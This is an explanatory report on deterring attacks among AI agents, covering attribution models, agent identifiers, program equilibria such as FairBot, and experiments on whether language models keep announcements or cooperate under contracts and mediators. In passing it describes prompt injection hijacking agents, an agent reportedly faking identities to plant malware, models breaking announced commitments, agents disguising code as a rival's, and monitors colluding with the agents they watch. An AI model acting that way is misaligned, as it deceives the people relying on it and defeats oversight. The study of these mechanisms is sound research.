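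The new system detects every attack by A, but a third of them now set off alarm 2. When alarm 2 goes off, the defender is only 38% sure that B is guilty, so it stops retaliating after that alarm, and B starts attacking whenever it can. The defender is then only 62% sure that A is guilty when alarm 1 goes off, so it stops retaliating after alarm 1 too, and A also attacks whenever it can. The share of rounds with an attack rises from 43% to 67%.

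Better evidence about who attacked can make attacks more common. Suppose there is one suspect, which would gain 1/3 from an attack and lose 1 if the defender retaliated. The defender retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure that the suspect attacked. An alarm sounds after 75% of attacks and in 25% of cases without an attack. In equilibrium, the suspect attacks 25% of the time. The defender then learns to recognise a piece of code that only this attacker uses, and finds it after a quarter of attacks. Retaliating only when it finds the code would not deter the suspect, because a 25% chance of losing 1 does not outweigh a gain of 1/3. The defender must therefore sometimes retaliate after an alarm without the code too. But such an alarm is now weaker evidence of an attack, since a real attack might have left the code behind. The defender will act on it only if attacks are more common, and in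 equilibrium they rise to 33%.

### Committing to a rule for retaliation

A defender that can commit avoids this last problem by binding itself to respond to the alarm as it did before it knew about the code. More generally, Baliga and colleagues show that when the defender commits to a retaliation rule in advance, every attacker attacks either less often or equally often. The defender, like the leader in a Stackelberg game, can then take into account how many attacks its rule will prevent.

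The best rule does not increase retaliation after every signal. In the following example, a single attacker gets the chance to attack in half of all rounds. It gains 0.25 or 1 from an attack, with equal probability.

| | No alarm | Weak alarm | Strong alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if there was no attack | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Probability if there was an attack | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Retaliation without commitment | 0 | 50% | 50% |
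| Retaliation with commitment | 0 | 0 | 75% |

The weak alarm is equally likely with or without an attack, so retaliating after it does not deter the attacker. Without commitment, the defender still retaliates after it half the time, because attacks are so common that half of all weak alarms follow a real attack. Attacking raises the risk of retaliation by only 17 percentage points, so the attacker attacks at every opportunity.

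With commitment, the defender retaliates more often after strong alarms. An attack now raises the attacker's risk of retaliation by 25 percentage points, just enough to deter it when it would gain 0.25. Attacks fall from half of all rounds to a quarter. Most weak alarms are then false, so the defender ignores them. If the defender loses 1 from each attack, its average loss falls from 0.43 to 0.26, including what it gains and loses by retaliating. Retaliation without an attack also falls, from 12.5% of rounds to 9.4%. The defender needs the commitment because, after a strong alarm, it is now only 50% sure there was an attack and would sometimes rather not retaliate.

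*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), by the same researchers, advises the United States to retaliate aggressively when an attack's origin is clear and hold back when it is not. It also recommends directing extra retaliation at the attackers who are easiest to deter. These are the attackers whose attacks are easy to attribute and who respond most to a higher risk of retaliation, and they may not be the most aggressive.

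A defender may also want to rule out mild responses. If a platform can either suspend an agent or slow it down, it will be tempted to slow it down whenever it is unsure who is guilty. Attackers who expect this have less to fear than if suspension were the only option. In the model, adding a harsher response never increases attacks, but the model leaves out wider dangers such as escalation.

### Do these results apply to AI agents?

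Software agents may not fit the model, which assumes a fixed list of suspects, each harmed by its own punishment. Suppose ten accounts run identical agents, and the evidence shows only that one of them attacked. Each account then has a 10% chance of being the attacker, which is too low for most defenders to act on. But if one operator owns eight of the accounts, there is an 80% chance that this operator is responsible. Anyone who can open accounts freely can therefore spread suspicion across many of them, unless the defender can trace them to their owner.

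*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" identification, which traces an AI's actions to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which tells AI agents apart as lasting units with coherent goals. The paper argues that the law will need both, because operators cannot fully control their agents and a penalty that falls on the wrong AI will not deter the guilty one. Deterrence is harder still if several copies of an AI pursue the same goal, because deleting the one that attacked may hardly set that goal back.

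Copies can also attack together. The model allows for simultaneous attacks only if their effects add up and the evidence about each is independent. Neither condition is likely to hold when a group of agents divides one attack into steps that look harmless on their own.

**Hijacked agents.** An attacker can plant instructions in a web page or message that another agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. The evidence then correctly identifies the agent that acted, but not whoever planted the instructions. Punishing the hijacked agent's operator does not deter the attacker, but it does give operators a reason to protect their agents, a benefit the model leaves out. Baliga and colleagues criticise a similar proposal to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack launched from their territory, arguing that an attack's apparent location is weak evidence of who ordered it.

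An attacker may try to frame another agent. According to US authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. Baliga and colleagues extend their model to include an attacker that can imitate others. The attacker does best by imitating agents that are aggressive, easy to imitate, and easy to detect and identify. Evidence pointing to such an agent is usually correct, so the defender is less likely to suspect an imitator.

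The imitator in this model only wants to escape blame. Another attacker, such as a seller in a market, might want the defender to punish a competitor. In a 2018 draft of the same paper, Baliga and colleagues found that such a "provocateur" strengthens their results when there are two possible attackers, but has more complicated effects when there are three or more. Language models can imitate others without being told to, as agents did in Anthropic's codebase experiment when they disguised their code as a rival's.

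**Operators.** If an agent doesn't care about punishment, a defender can punish its operator instead. This works to the extent that the operator can prevent attacks, such as by narrowing the agent's permissions or monitoring it more closely. The threat has to encourage these precautions because the operator may not have wanted an attack. For example, Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

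Punishing operators can also discourage them from coming forward. Suppose an operator finds that its agent has attacked someone, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the victim will trace the attack. If the penalty is 10 either way, the operator expects to lose 3 by staying silent and 10 by confessing. It will confess only if the penalty for doing so is below 3. Victims that rely on confessions, as Hugging Face did, therefore have reason to commit to a lower penalty for operators who report their own agents. But if that penalty is too low, operators will have little reason to prevent attacks.

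### Identifiers for agents

Several researchers propose making attribution easier by giving agents identities that others can check. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts of such a system. Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a person or company. Certificates are verifiable claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID uniquely identifies one running instance of an agent and can include its certificates.

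An agent ID could connect an agent's actions on different platforms. It could also connect the agent to the sub-agents it creates, which matters if the agent splits a harmful task among them. Existing identifiers are less reliable. Internet addresses change, and several users may share one. A login token works with only one service and cannot connect an agent to its sub-agents.

An ID does not have to reveal the operator's name to everyone. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and disclose it when someone needs to take legal action, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. But Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could put people at risk and discourage whistleblowing. Leaked activity logs could also help attackers find valuable targets.

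IDs work best for agents that want others to recognise them. An attacker has no reason to attach an ID to its attack, so a platform would have to refuse agents without one. That is difficult on platforms that also serve people and ordinary software, which don't have these IDs. An attacker may also invent an identity. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one agent had faked identities to plant malware.

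Attackers can steal IDs too. By the reasoning about imitation above, the more reliably an ID identifies its owner, the more useful it is to a thief. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) points out that an ordinary cryptographic key proves neither who is operating an agent nor that its code is unchanged. Its prototype therefore combines a biometric check of the operator with cryptographic proof of which program is running. This would make it harder to use a stolen ID or secretly replace an agent's code. But a prompt injection could still get past the code check, because it changes what the agent reads rather than the program.

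A certificate is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without it. It is also unclear which actions an ID should cover, since linking every mouse click to an agent is probably infeasible.

Arbel and colleagues propose a more radical solution, the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. The company would hold money and computing power that the agents need for their own goals, so the threat of losing them in a lawsuit could deter the agents directly. It would sign its contracts and other legal acts with a digital certificate. However, an agent could still attack without using the certificate, and the victim would then need other evidence to connect the attack to the company.

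In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* called for standardised agent IDs and model registries, and for liability rules and insurance. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no technical standard yet covers the whole process by which people delegate tasks to agents, and no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents. An ID makes it easier to find an attacker's operator, but it will not deter the operator unless someone can then impose a penalty.

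## How can an agent make a commitment that others can verify?

A defender can announce that it will penalize anyone who attacks it, but the announcement is not binding, and the attacker cannot verify it.

### How often do models do what they announce?

*When Agents Lie*, published in July 2026, measured how often language models do what they say they will do. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent first wrote a private plan that covered both its action and what it would tell the others. The agents then announced their actions one after another. After all the announcements, each agent chose its real action, which could differ from the one it had announced. At the end of each round, the agents saw what everyone had announced and done. The table shows the percentage of announcements that agents broke when all five ran the same model.

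| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 96.7 | 26.7 | 98.4 |
| Going to a bar that is fun only if under half go | 49.3 | 36.6 | 98.6 |
| Fishing in a lake that can collapse | 74.2 | 53.8 | 10.1 |
| Waiting for someone else to volunteer | 29.2 | 61.9 | 65.7 |
| Paying into a shared pot | 25.5 | 19.8 | 87.6 |
| Joint work paid by the lowest effort | 15.3 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

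No model was honest or dishonest throughout. Claude kept every announcement it made in the last game, where an agent gains nothing by misleading the others about its effort, but broke most of those it made in the volunteering game. An agent that knows only which model its counterpart runs therefore can't tell how much to trust that counterpart.

The restaurant game is a social dilemma. Each diner gets 3 if all five order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but a diner who switches to the expensive dish alone gets 6.8. In the first round, every Claude agent announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. In the second, the agents were more honest but no more cooperative. They broke only 6% of their announcements because they had started to announce that they would order the expensive dish, and they still earned 2 each.

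Agents sometimes break their announcements without harming anyone. Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which earned them 2.99 each. In the volunteering game, GPT-5.2 broke most of its broken announcements because it changed its mind after hearing the other agents. Only 4.5% of the breaks were already in its private plans.

Announcements did the most damage when one side believed them and the other didn't. In the restaurant game, a single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. The Llama agent tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would. It did slightly worse when it announced last, after hearing all the others. However, two Llama agents among three GPT-5.2 agents earned more than the GPT-5.2 agents.

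### A program that cooperates only with its copy

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a way to make a commitment that the other side can check. Each player submits a program to play the game on its behalf, and each program receives the other's source code before it acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit this program:

```
if other_program == this_program:
    cooperate
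else:
    defect
```

The first line compares the text of the two programs character by character. If the texts are identical, the second line makes the program cooperate. The last two lines make it defect against every other program, including those that would have cooperated. The program needs its own text for the comparison, and programmers have standard techniques for writing code that can reproduce itself.

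Suppose both players submit this program in a game with the payoffs from the first section. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other player's program defects. The player who switched then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Neither player can gain by being the only one to switch, so the pair is a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

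The players now cooperate in a game they play only once, which neither could achieve by choosing actions directly. In the ordinary game, a player can defect without changing the other's choice to cooperate. Here, a player can defect only by submitting a different program, and the other program responds to the difference. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so being able to read code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

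The equilibrium is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Agents from different companies would almost never have identical code, and even if they did, a routine update to one would end their cooperation. A program could carry a list of acceptable partners, but somebody would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

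### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

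The outcome is much less obvious when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and the other's choice depends on what it can prove about the first. This seems circular, so one might expect both to defect.

In fact they cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" about some statement. Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove the statement itself. Surprisingly, this means a trustworthy system cannot prove the same about every statement, because it would then prove false ones too. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, applying the theorem to a contradiction gives Gödel's result that such a system can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

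*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) applies the theorem to FairBot step by step:

1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If P has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, so P is true.
3. Step 2 follows directly from FairBot's code, so the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

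The argument depends only on what the programs do, not on their text. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use somewhat different proof systems. A real program cannot search forever, but a version of FairBot that checks only proofs up to a certain length also cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough.

Small changes in the rule can reverse the result. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, although its rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The reasoning is the same as for two FairBots, with "defects" in place of "cooperates". Against the length-limited FairBot, the program cooperates while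 FairBot defects. An agent that publishes its rule therefore has to choose carefully what it does when it finds no proof.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, although it would get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it defects against unconditional cooperators. An agent that would never retaliate is therefore not safe among PrudentBots, even though they can read its code and verify that it is peaceful.

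### Simulating the other program

A program could run the other program to see what it does, instead of searching for a proof. If both try this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simple solution. With a small probability, the program cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program responds to it and does the same.

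If this probability is 5%, the chain of simulations between two such programs stops after 20 levels on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each of the others copies it, so both players always get 3. A program that always defects meets cooperation 5% of the time and gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average. It occasionally exploits its opponent, but it still gets less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

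Neither method is yet practical for arbitrary code. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes an open tournament in 2013 in which programs could read one another's source code. Analysing this code was so difficult that the top three programs ignored it and played randomly. Duclaux and colleagues worked out mathematically what their proof-searching programs would do, because running the searches would take too long. According to Glass, later work found that simulation without a shared source of randomness cannot reach every outcome that comparing code can.

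### What can conditional commitments achieve?

In 2010, Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved the commitment folk theorem for two-player games with conditional commitments. Each player chooses a commitment device, such as a program or contract, that fixes an action depending on the other player's device. The players can then sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least the lowest payoff the other could force on them. A player can also choose to play without committing.

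The proof uses devices much like Tennenholtz's program. Each device plays its part in the target outcome if the other device is the expected one, and otherwise holds the other player to its lowest payoff. The folk theorem for repeated games also allows many outcomes, but it requires patient players who interact repeatedly. Commitment devices need only one interaction because the punishment is already in place when the other player chooses.

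In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always get at least 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation is therefore possible, but so are much less equal outcomes. For example, a shared coin flip could decide whether both cooperate or A defects while B cooperates. A then averages 4 and B averages 1.5. If B refused this arrangement, A's device would defect and B would get at most 1, so B still has no reason to refuse. The theorem does not determine which outcome the players will choose, and each would like to set the terms. A later section covers the conflicts this can cause and how programs might renegotiate.

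The result depends on strong assumptions. The players must know the game and each other's payoffs. Each player's device must be visible to the other's, and the device shown must be the one that acts. Each player must describe its device in a form that the other player's device can interpret. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that agents may implement commitments in incompatible ways.

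### Why secrets cause conflict

The assumption that players know each other's payoffs is often false. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example of two countries that dispute a territory. Country 1 proposes a split without knowing how strong Country 2's army is, and if Country 2 refuses, they fight.

Suppose the territory is worth 1 and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 wins a war 70% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak, so war is worth 0.6 to a strong Country 2 and 0.2 to a weak one. Country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that Country 2 is strong. Country 1 could offer 0.6, which Country 2 always accepts, and keep 0.4. If it offers 0.2, a weak Country 2 accepts and a strong one fights.

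| Country 1's offer | If Country 2 is weak (80%) | If Country 2 is strong (20%) | Country 1's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Peace, Country 1 gets 0.4 | Peace, Country 1 gets 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | Peace, Country 1 gets 0.8 | War, Country 1 gets 0.2 | 0.68 |

Country 1 makes the low offer, so war breaks out one time in five. Each war destroys value worth 0.2, although a split of 0.3 and 0.7 would have left both sides better off than fighting. A strong Country 2 can't avoid war by saying it is strong, because a weak one would say the same.

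Economists have found that players often reveal such secrets voluntarily if they can prove what they say. The strongest have a reason to show their strength, then the next strongest do, until silence is a sign of weakness. But inspectors who confirmed that Country 2's army was strong would also learn about a weak point in its defences, which Country 1 could then attack, so Country 2 keeps everything secret. An AI agent has the same problem if the logs that prove it can withstand an attack also reveal its vulnerabilities.

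Di Giovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Country 2's device reveals its information only if Country 1's device is bound to offer a fair split and leave the weak point alone. If Country 1 submits a different device, it learns nothing and is punished. With such devices, the players can reach any outcome that gives each of them at least as much as it could secure if the others punished it and kept their information secret from it, including every efficient one.

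Earlier work by the economist Françoise Forges let agents make conditional commitments but not prove private information. Agreements therefore had to give nobody a reason to lie about their own situation, which rules out some efficient outcomes. Proof removes this restriction where it is possible. A country can admit inspectors, but it is unclear how an AI agent would prove what its owner is willing to accept. Di Giovanni and Clifton present their result as an upper limit on what very transparent agents could achieve.

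### Can language models read and write such programs?

Language models could make these ideas more practical because they can interpret code that is too complicated for a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing strategy names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance.

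This accuracy could be enough to support cooperation. Suppose an agent cooperates only with programs it judges to be cooperative, and its judgments are correct with probability a. A program that cooperates with the agent gets 3a on average, while one that defects gets 5(1 − a) + a. Cooperating is better if a is above 5/7, or about 71%. At 88%, a cooperator gets 2.64 and a defector gets 1.48. The calculation assumes that the agent misjudges both kinds of program equally often, but an attacker would write its code to look cooperative.

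In a second experiment, agents running the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, and rewrote them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous code. Some agents were told to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents wrote misleading code and tried to exploit weaknesses in their opponents' programs, but they did not substantially outperform the others. In a simulation where successful types became more common, both the honest and the deceptive type could take over in the prisoner's dilemma, while the pure payoff maximizers won in a more complicated coin-collecting game.

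The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round, then mostly stopped and relied on how the opponents had behaved. They could do this because each program played the underlying game ten times, so simple strategies such as tit-for-tat worked well. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about single encounters, where reading code is the only way to make cooperation conditional. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are likely to read code better.

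In Glass's game, each strategy is a short document in plain English instead of code. A "dictator" either shares an endowment of 60 equally or takes all of it, and the recipient has no say. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Glass assumes that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43. Each of the nine strategies played both roles against the others and against a copy of itself.

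The winning strategy, "Mirror", shares if and only if the other would share with it, and it scored 59.1. The strategy that always shared came next to last with 48.1. The one that always took came last with 40.4, because almost no other strategy shared with it. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judged the same documents, they agreed with Opus on 97.5% and 96.3% of decisions, respectively.

When Mirror meets a copy of itself, its rule allows both copies to share or both to take. FairBot resolves this circularity through Löb's theorem, but here the language model interpreted a strategy based on reciprocity as one meant to share. Agents that rely on such an interpretation need to be confident that others will interpret the text the same way.

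Two of the most successful strategies fought each other. "Cooperation coalition" takes from anyone who shares with defectors, including unconditional sharers, because such sharing makes defection profitable. "Chivalry" takes from anyone who would take from an unconditional sharer. Both reward cooperation and punish selfishness, but they differ on whether taking from unconditional sharers counts as an attack, so they fight even though each can verify the other's commitment by reading its rule.

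The game also leaves out the hardest problem for real agents, which is that an agent can publish a cooperative document and then act differently. This can't happen in the game because the judge always applies the published strategy.

### Transparent code can help agents collude

Programs that can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma can also collude at other people's expense. If two sellers both submit the program that checks for an exact copy, and "cooperate" means charging a high price, they can keep prices high even in a single sale. They don't need a history of past dealings that a regulator could search for suspicious patterns.

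Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI agents whose job is to check one another, such as a monitor and the agent it watches. If the agents cooperate by covering up for each other, the people who rely on the monitor lose. The researchers simulated eight simple programs and varied how much each could learn about its opponent, from nothing (0) to exactly which program it was (1). They also varied how cautious the programs were. At a caution level of 0.8, a program cooperated only if it assigned at least an 80% probability to its opponent being one it would cooperate with.

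At this level, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency. These numbers are specific to eight small programs, and some depend on an assumption about an unsolved question concerning the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

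A theorem in the same paper suggests how to limit the danger. If each player can switch to a program that takes any action without changing what the other player sees, pure program equilibria lead only to outcomes that were already equilibria of the original game. A platform might therefore reveal only the part of each agent's code that controls its response to attacks and hide the part that sets prices. Sellers could then verify threats of retaliation but could not make their prices depend on each other's pricing code. This works only if the two parts are separate, since sellers could otherwise use retaliation to punish price cuts.

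### Smart contracts and secure hardware

All of these results assume that the program others read is the one that acts. One way to ensure this is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain (a shared record that many computers maintain) that runs as published unless its own code allows changes. The defender in the attack game could put a deposit of 1.5 into a smart contract that destroys the money if the defender lets an attack pass. Anyone can read the contract and confirm that the money is there. A smart contract also solves the problem with Schelling's house buyer, whose bet with a third party would not bind him if the third party agreed to cancel it.

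However, a smart contract cannot observe whether an attack took place on a company's server. Someone has to report it, and that person can lie or take a bribe. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes several other weaknesses that people already exploit for money. Most of these researchers work for blockchain organisations and favour the technology, which makes their list of its problems more persuasive.

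The operators who add transactions to a blockchain see them first and choose their order, so they can insert their own just before or after someone else's and profit from what they have seen. Order also matters for commitments, because the agent that commits first can often dictate terms. Agents therefore have a reason to bribe these operators, or to flood the network so that a rival's commitment arrives too late.

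Agents that don't want to publish their code can ask an intermediary to confirm what they are running. But the intermediary can take a bribe to give false confirmation, and no single agent can prove that the intermediary cheated. Agents need similar trust in mediators that act on their behalf, which the next section covers.

Many systems assume that participants will comply, but monitor them and confiscate the deposits of those who don't. This penalty is too small when breaking a commitment occasionally brings a very large gain. Sun and colleagues mention an attack that exploited such an imbalance and caused losses of $20 million.

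Cryptography offers a stronger guarantee. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular program produced a particular output without revealing the program. An agent could use one to prove that it is running the model it promised to run. In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported that producing such a proof made a model the size of GPT-2 take 10 to 20 times as long to run. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the method would have to become far more efficient before agents could use it for every action.

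Secure hardware is a faster way to make a commitment verifiable. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change, and sign a statement identifying the program. Other agents have to trust the manufacturer and the chip's design, but researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips. The owner can also switch the machine off, so a commitment to retaliate needs a backup that the owner does not control.

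### Does showing a model's weights prove what it will do?

A language-model agent could publish its prompt and its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Another agent could then run the model with the same input and random choices and get essentially the same output. But a threat of retaliation covers every possible attack, and billions of weights are far harder to reason about than a few lines of code that implement "if attacked, retaliate". Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that a large gap remains between their small programs and language models, and they hope that research into models' internal workings will help close it.

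Without a proof, others have to rely on tests. If a model retaliates in 100 out of 100 randomly chosen test attacks, they can be 95% confident that it would fail to retaliate in fewer than about 3% of similar cases. But an attacker will look for the cases where the model gives in, rather than choosing at random. Duclaux and colleagues add that tests, like the regulator's simulated exchange in the first section, can discourage misconduct only if a program cannot tell them apart from the real interaction.

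The same model weights can also produce conflicting actions under different instructions, as in Anthropic's codebase experiment. Publishing the prompt along with the weights would help, but a change of style alone can have a large effect on behavior, as it did on GPT-5.2's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A prompt that tells a model to retaliate is good evidence of what its owner wants but weaker evidence of what the model will do, especially after an attacker has added its own text.

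Publishing weights can make an agent easier to attack. An attacker with its own copy can try thousands of messages in private until it finds one that stops the model from retaliating. The country with a weak point faces the same problem, and conditional disclosure is one possible answer. For example, the agent could let others test its model on secure hardware that limits the number of attempts and keeps the weights hidden.

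A more promising approach is to put the commitment in a short conventional program, separate from the neural network. The program could hold the deposit or control access to shared files, and cut off any agent that deletes another's work. Others could read the program, prove how it behaves and check that it is running. The language model would do everything else but could not override the program. The program can act on its own only against attacks that a fixed rule can identify, such as deletion without permission. If it relies on the language model to judge whether an attack took place, an attacker can still escape punishment by deceiving the model.

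## Do contracts and mediators sustain cooperation better than repetition and reputation?

Contracts and mediators put a commitment into a fixed rule outside the language model, while repetition and reputation rely on the agents to reward and punish one another. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared all four mechanisms on the same games and models, in more than 50,000 decisions.

### Four mechanisms in one game

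In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

With repetition, the same two players meet in every round, and each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another. A trigger strategy needs a chance of at least 50% to sustain cooperation in this game.

With reputation, players change partners every round but can see what a new partner did in its last three rounds. If A cheats B, C can later refuse to cooperate with A. The simpler of two versions shows only the partner's own games. The fuller version also shows the histories of the agents that partner played, which can help C tell whether a past defection was an attack or a punishment.

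A mediator acts for any player that delegates to it, following a rule everyone knows in advance. A good rule for this game is to cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. The table shows A's payoffs.

| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **A defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse for A than defecting, and it is better if B delegates too. This would no longer hold if the mediator also cooperated on behalf of a lone delegator, because A could then get 3 instead of 2 by defecting against a delegating B.

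A contract attaches payments to actions. Suppose that a player who defects must pay the other 2. A player who defects against a cooperator then gets 3 − 2 = 1, while the cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2. If both defect, the payments cancel out and each gets 1. A player therefore gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 makes cooperating the better choice, because a player gains 1 by defecting in the original game. The contract applies only if both players sign it.

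The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, all voted, and the winning proposal became available in the game.

### What the theory guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation. With a mediator or a contract, players can obtain, in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the payoffs of any outcome that they all prefer to some Nash equilibrium of the original game. Mutual cooperation is such an outcome here, because both players prefer it to mutual defection. The same result holds for repetition and the fuller version of reputation if another round is likely enough.

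The proof for repetition uses a trigger strategy, and the proofs for the other mechanisms adapt it. With mediation, for example, everyone proposes the same good mediator and delegates to it, but they all play the bad equilibrium if a different mediator wins the vote.

The guarantee is weaker for the simple version of reputation, where cooperation is a Nash equilibrium but may depend on threats that are not credible. It is also weaker when players see only a few past rounds, as they did in the experiments. The tested forms of repetition and reputation therefore had somewhat less theoretical support than the contracts and mediators.

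The theorem also does not rule out mutual defection, because under every mechanism it is still a subgame-perfect equilibrium for everyone to defect and reject any contract. But the four mechanisms at least make cooperation possible, which cheap talk and a Stackelberg leader's commitment do not.

### How much did the models cooperate?

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points. They gave the actions neutral labels to discourage memorized answers, but Gemini still recognized "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" from the payoffs.

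The other three games were also social dilemmas:

- In the public goods game, three players each keep 1 unit or put it into a pot, which grows by half before the players split it equally.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers choose prices from 2 to 5, and the cheaper seller gains at the other's expense.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with a second, who decides whether to share the returns.

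Every combination of models played every game three times, except under reputation, where partners changed at random. In the table, 0% is the average payoff if everyone defects and 100% the average if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 58.7 | 99.2 |
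| Reputation, simple | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32.1 | – |
| Reputation, fuller | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 22.7 | – |
| Mediator | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 69.5 | 100 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80.1 | 99.9 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, these percentages are also the share of cooperative choices. Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. Most of the remaining cooperation came from GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time outside the public goods game.

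Repetition did best only in the trust game. Once the first player in that game has invested, the two players get 20 in total whether the second shares or keeps everything. The 89% therefore measures how often first players invested and gives little information about whether second players shared. Repetition did much worse in the public goods game, where a player that punishes one free-rider also hurts the third player.

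The last column shows a simulation in which users gradually switch to models that earn more. This selection removed the few cooperators when there was no mechanism, but with a mechanism it raised cooperation to nearly 100%, because models that defected or failed to delegate earned less and disappeared. After selection, repetition did as well as contracts, so in this experiment contracts had an advantage mainly in mixed populations that include weaker models. Tewolde and colleagues could not run the same simulation for reputation.

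Payoffs can be split unequally even when the average is high. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have got if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. These figures varied widely between runs, but they show that a model can lose more than it gains from the contracts it signs. Selection reduced this problem, as GPT-4o and Qwen, which still sometimes defected, became rarer.

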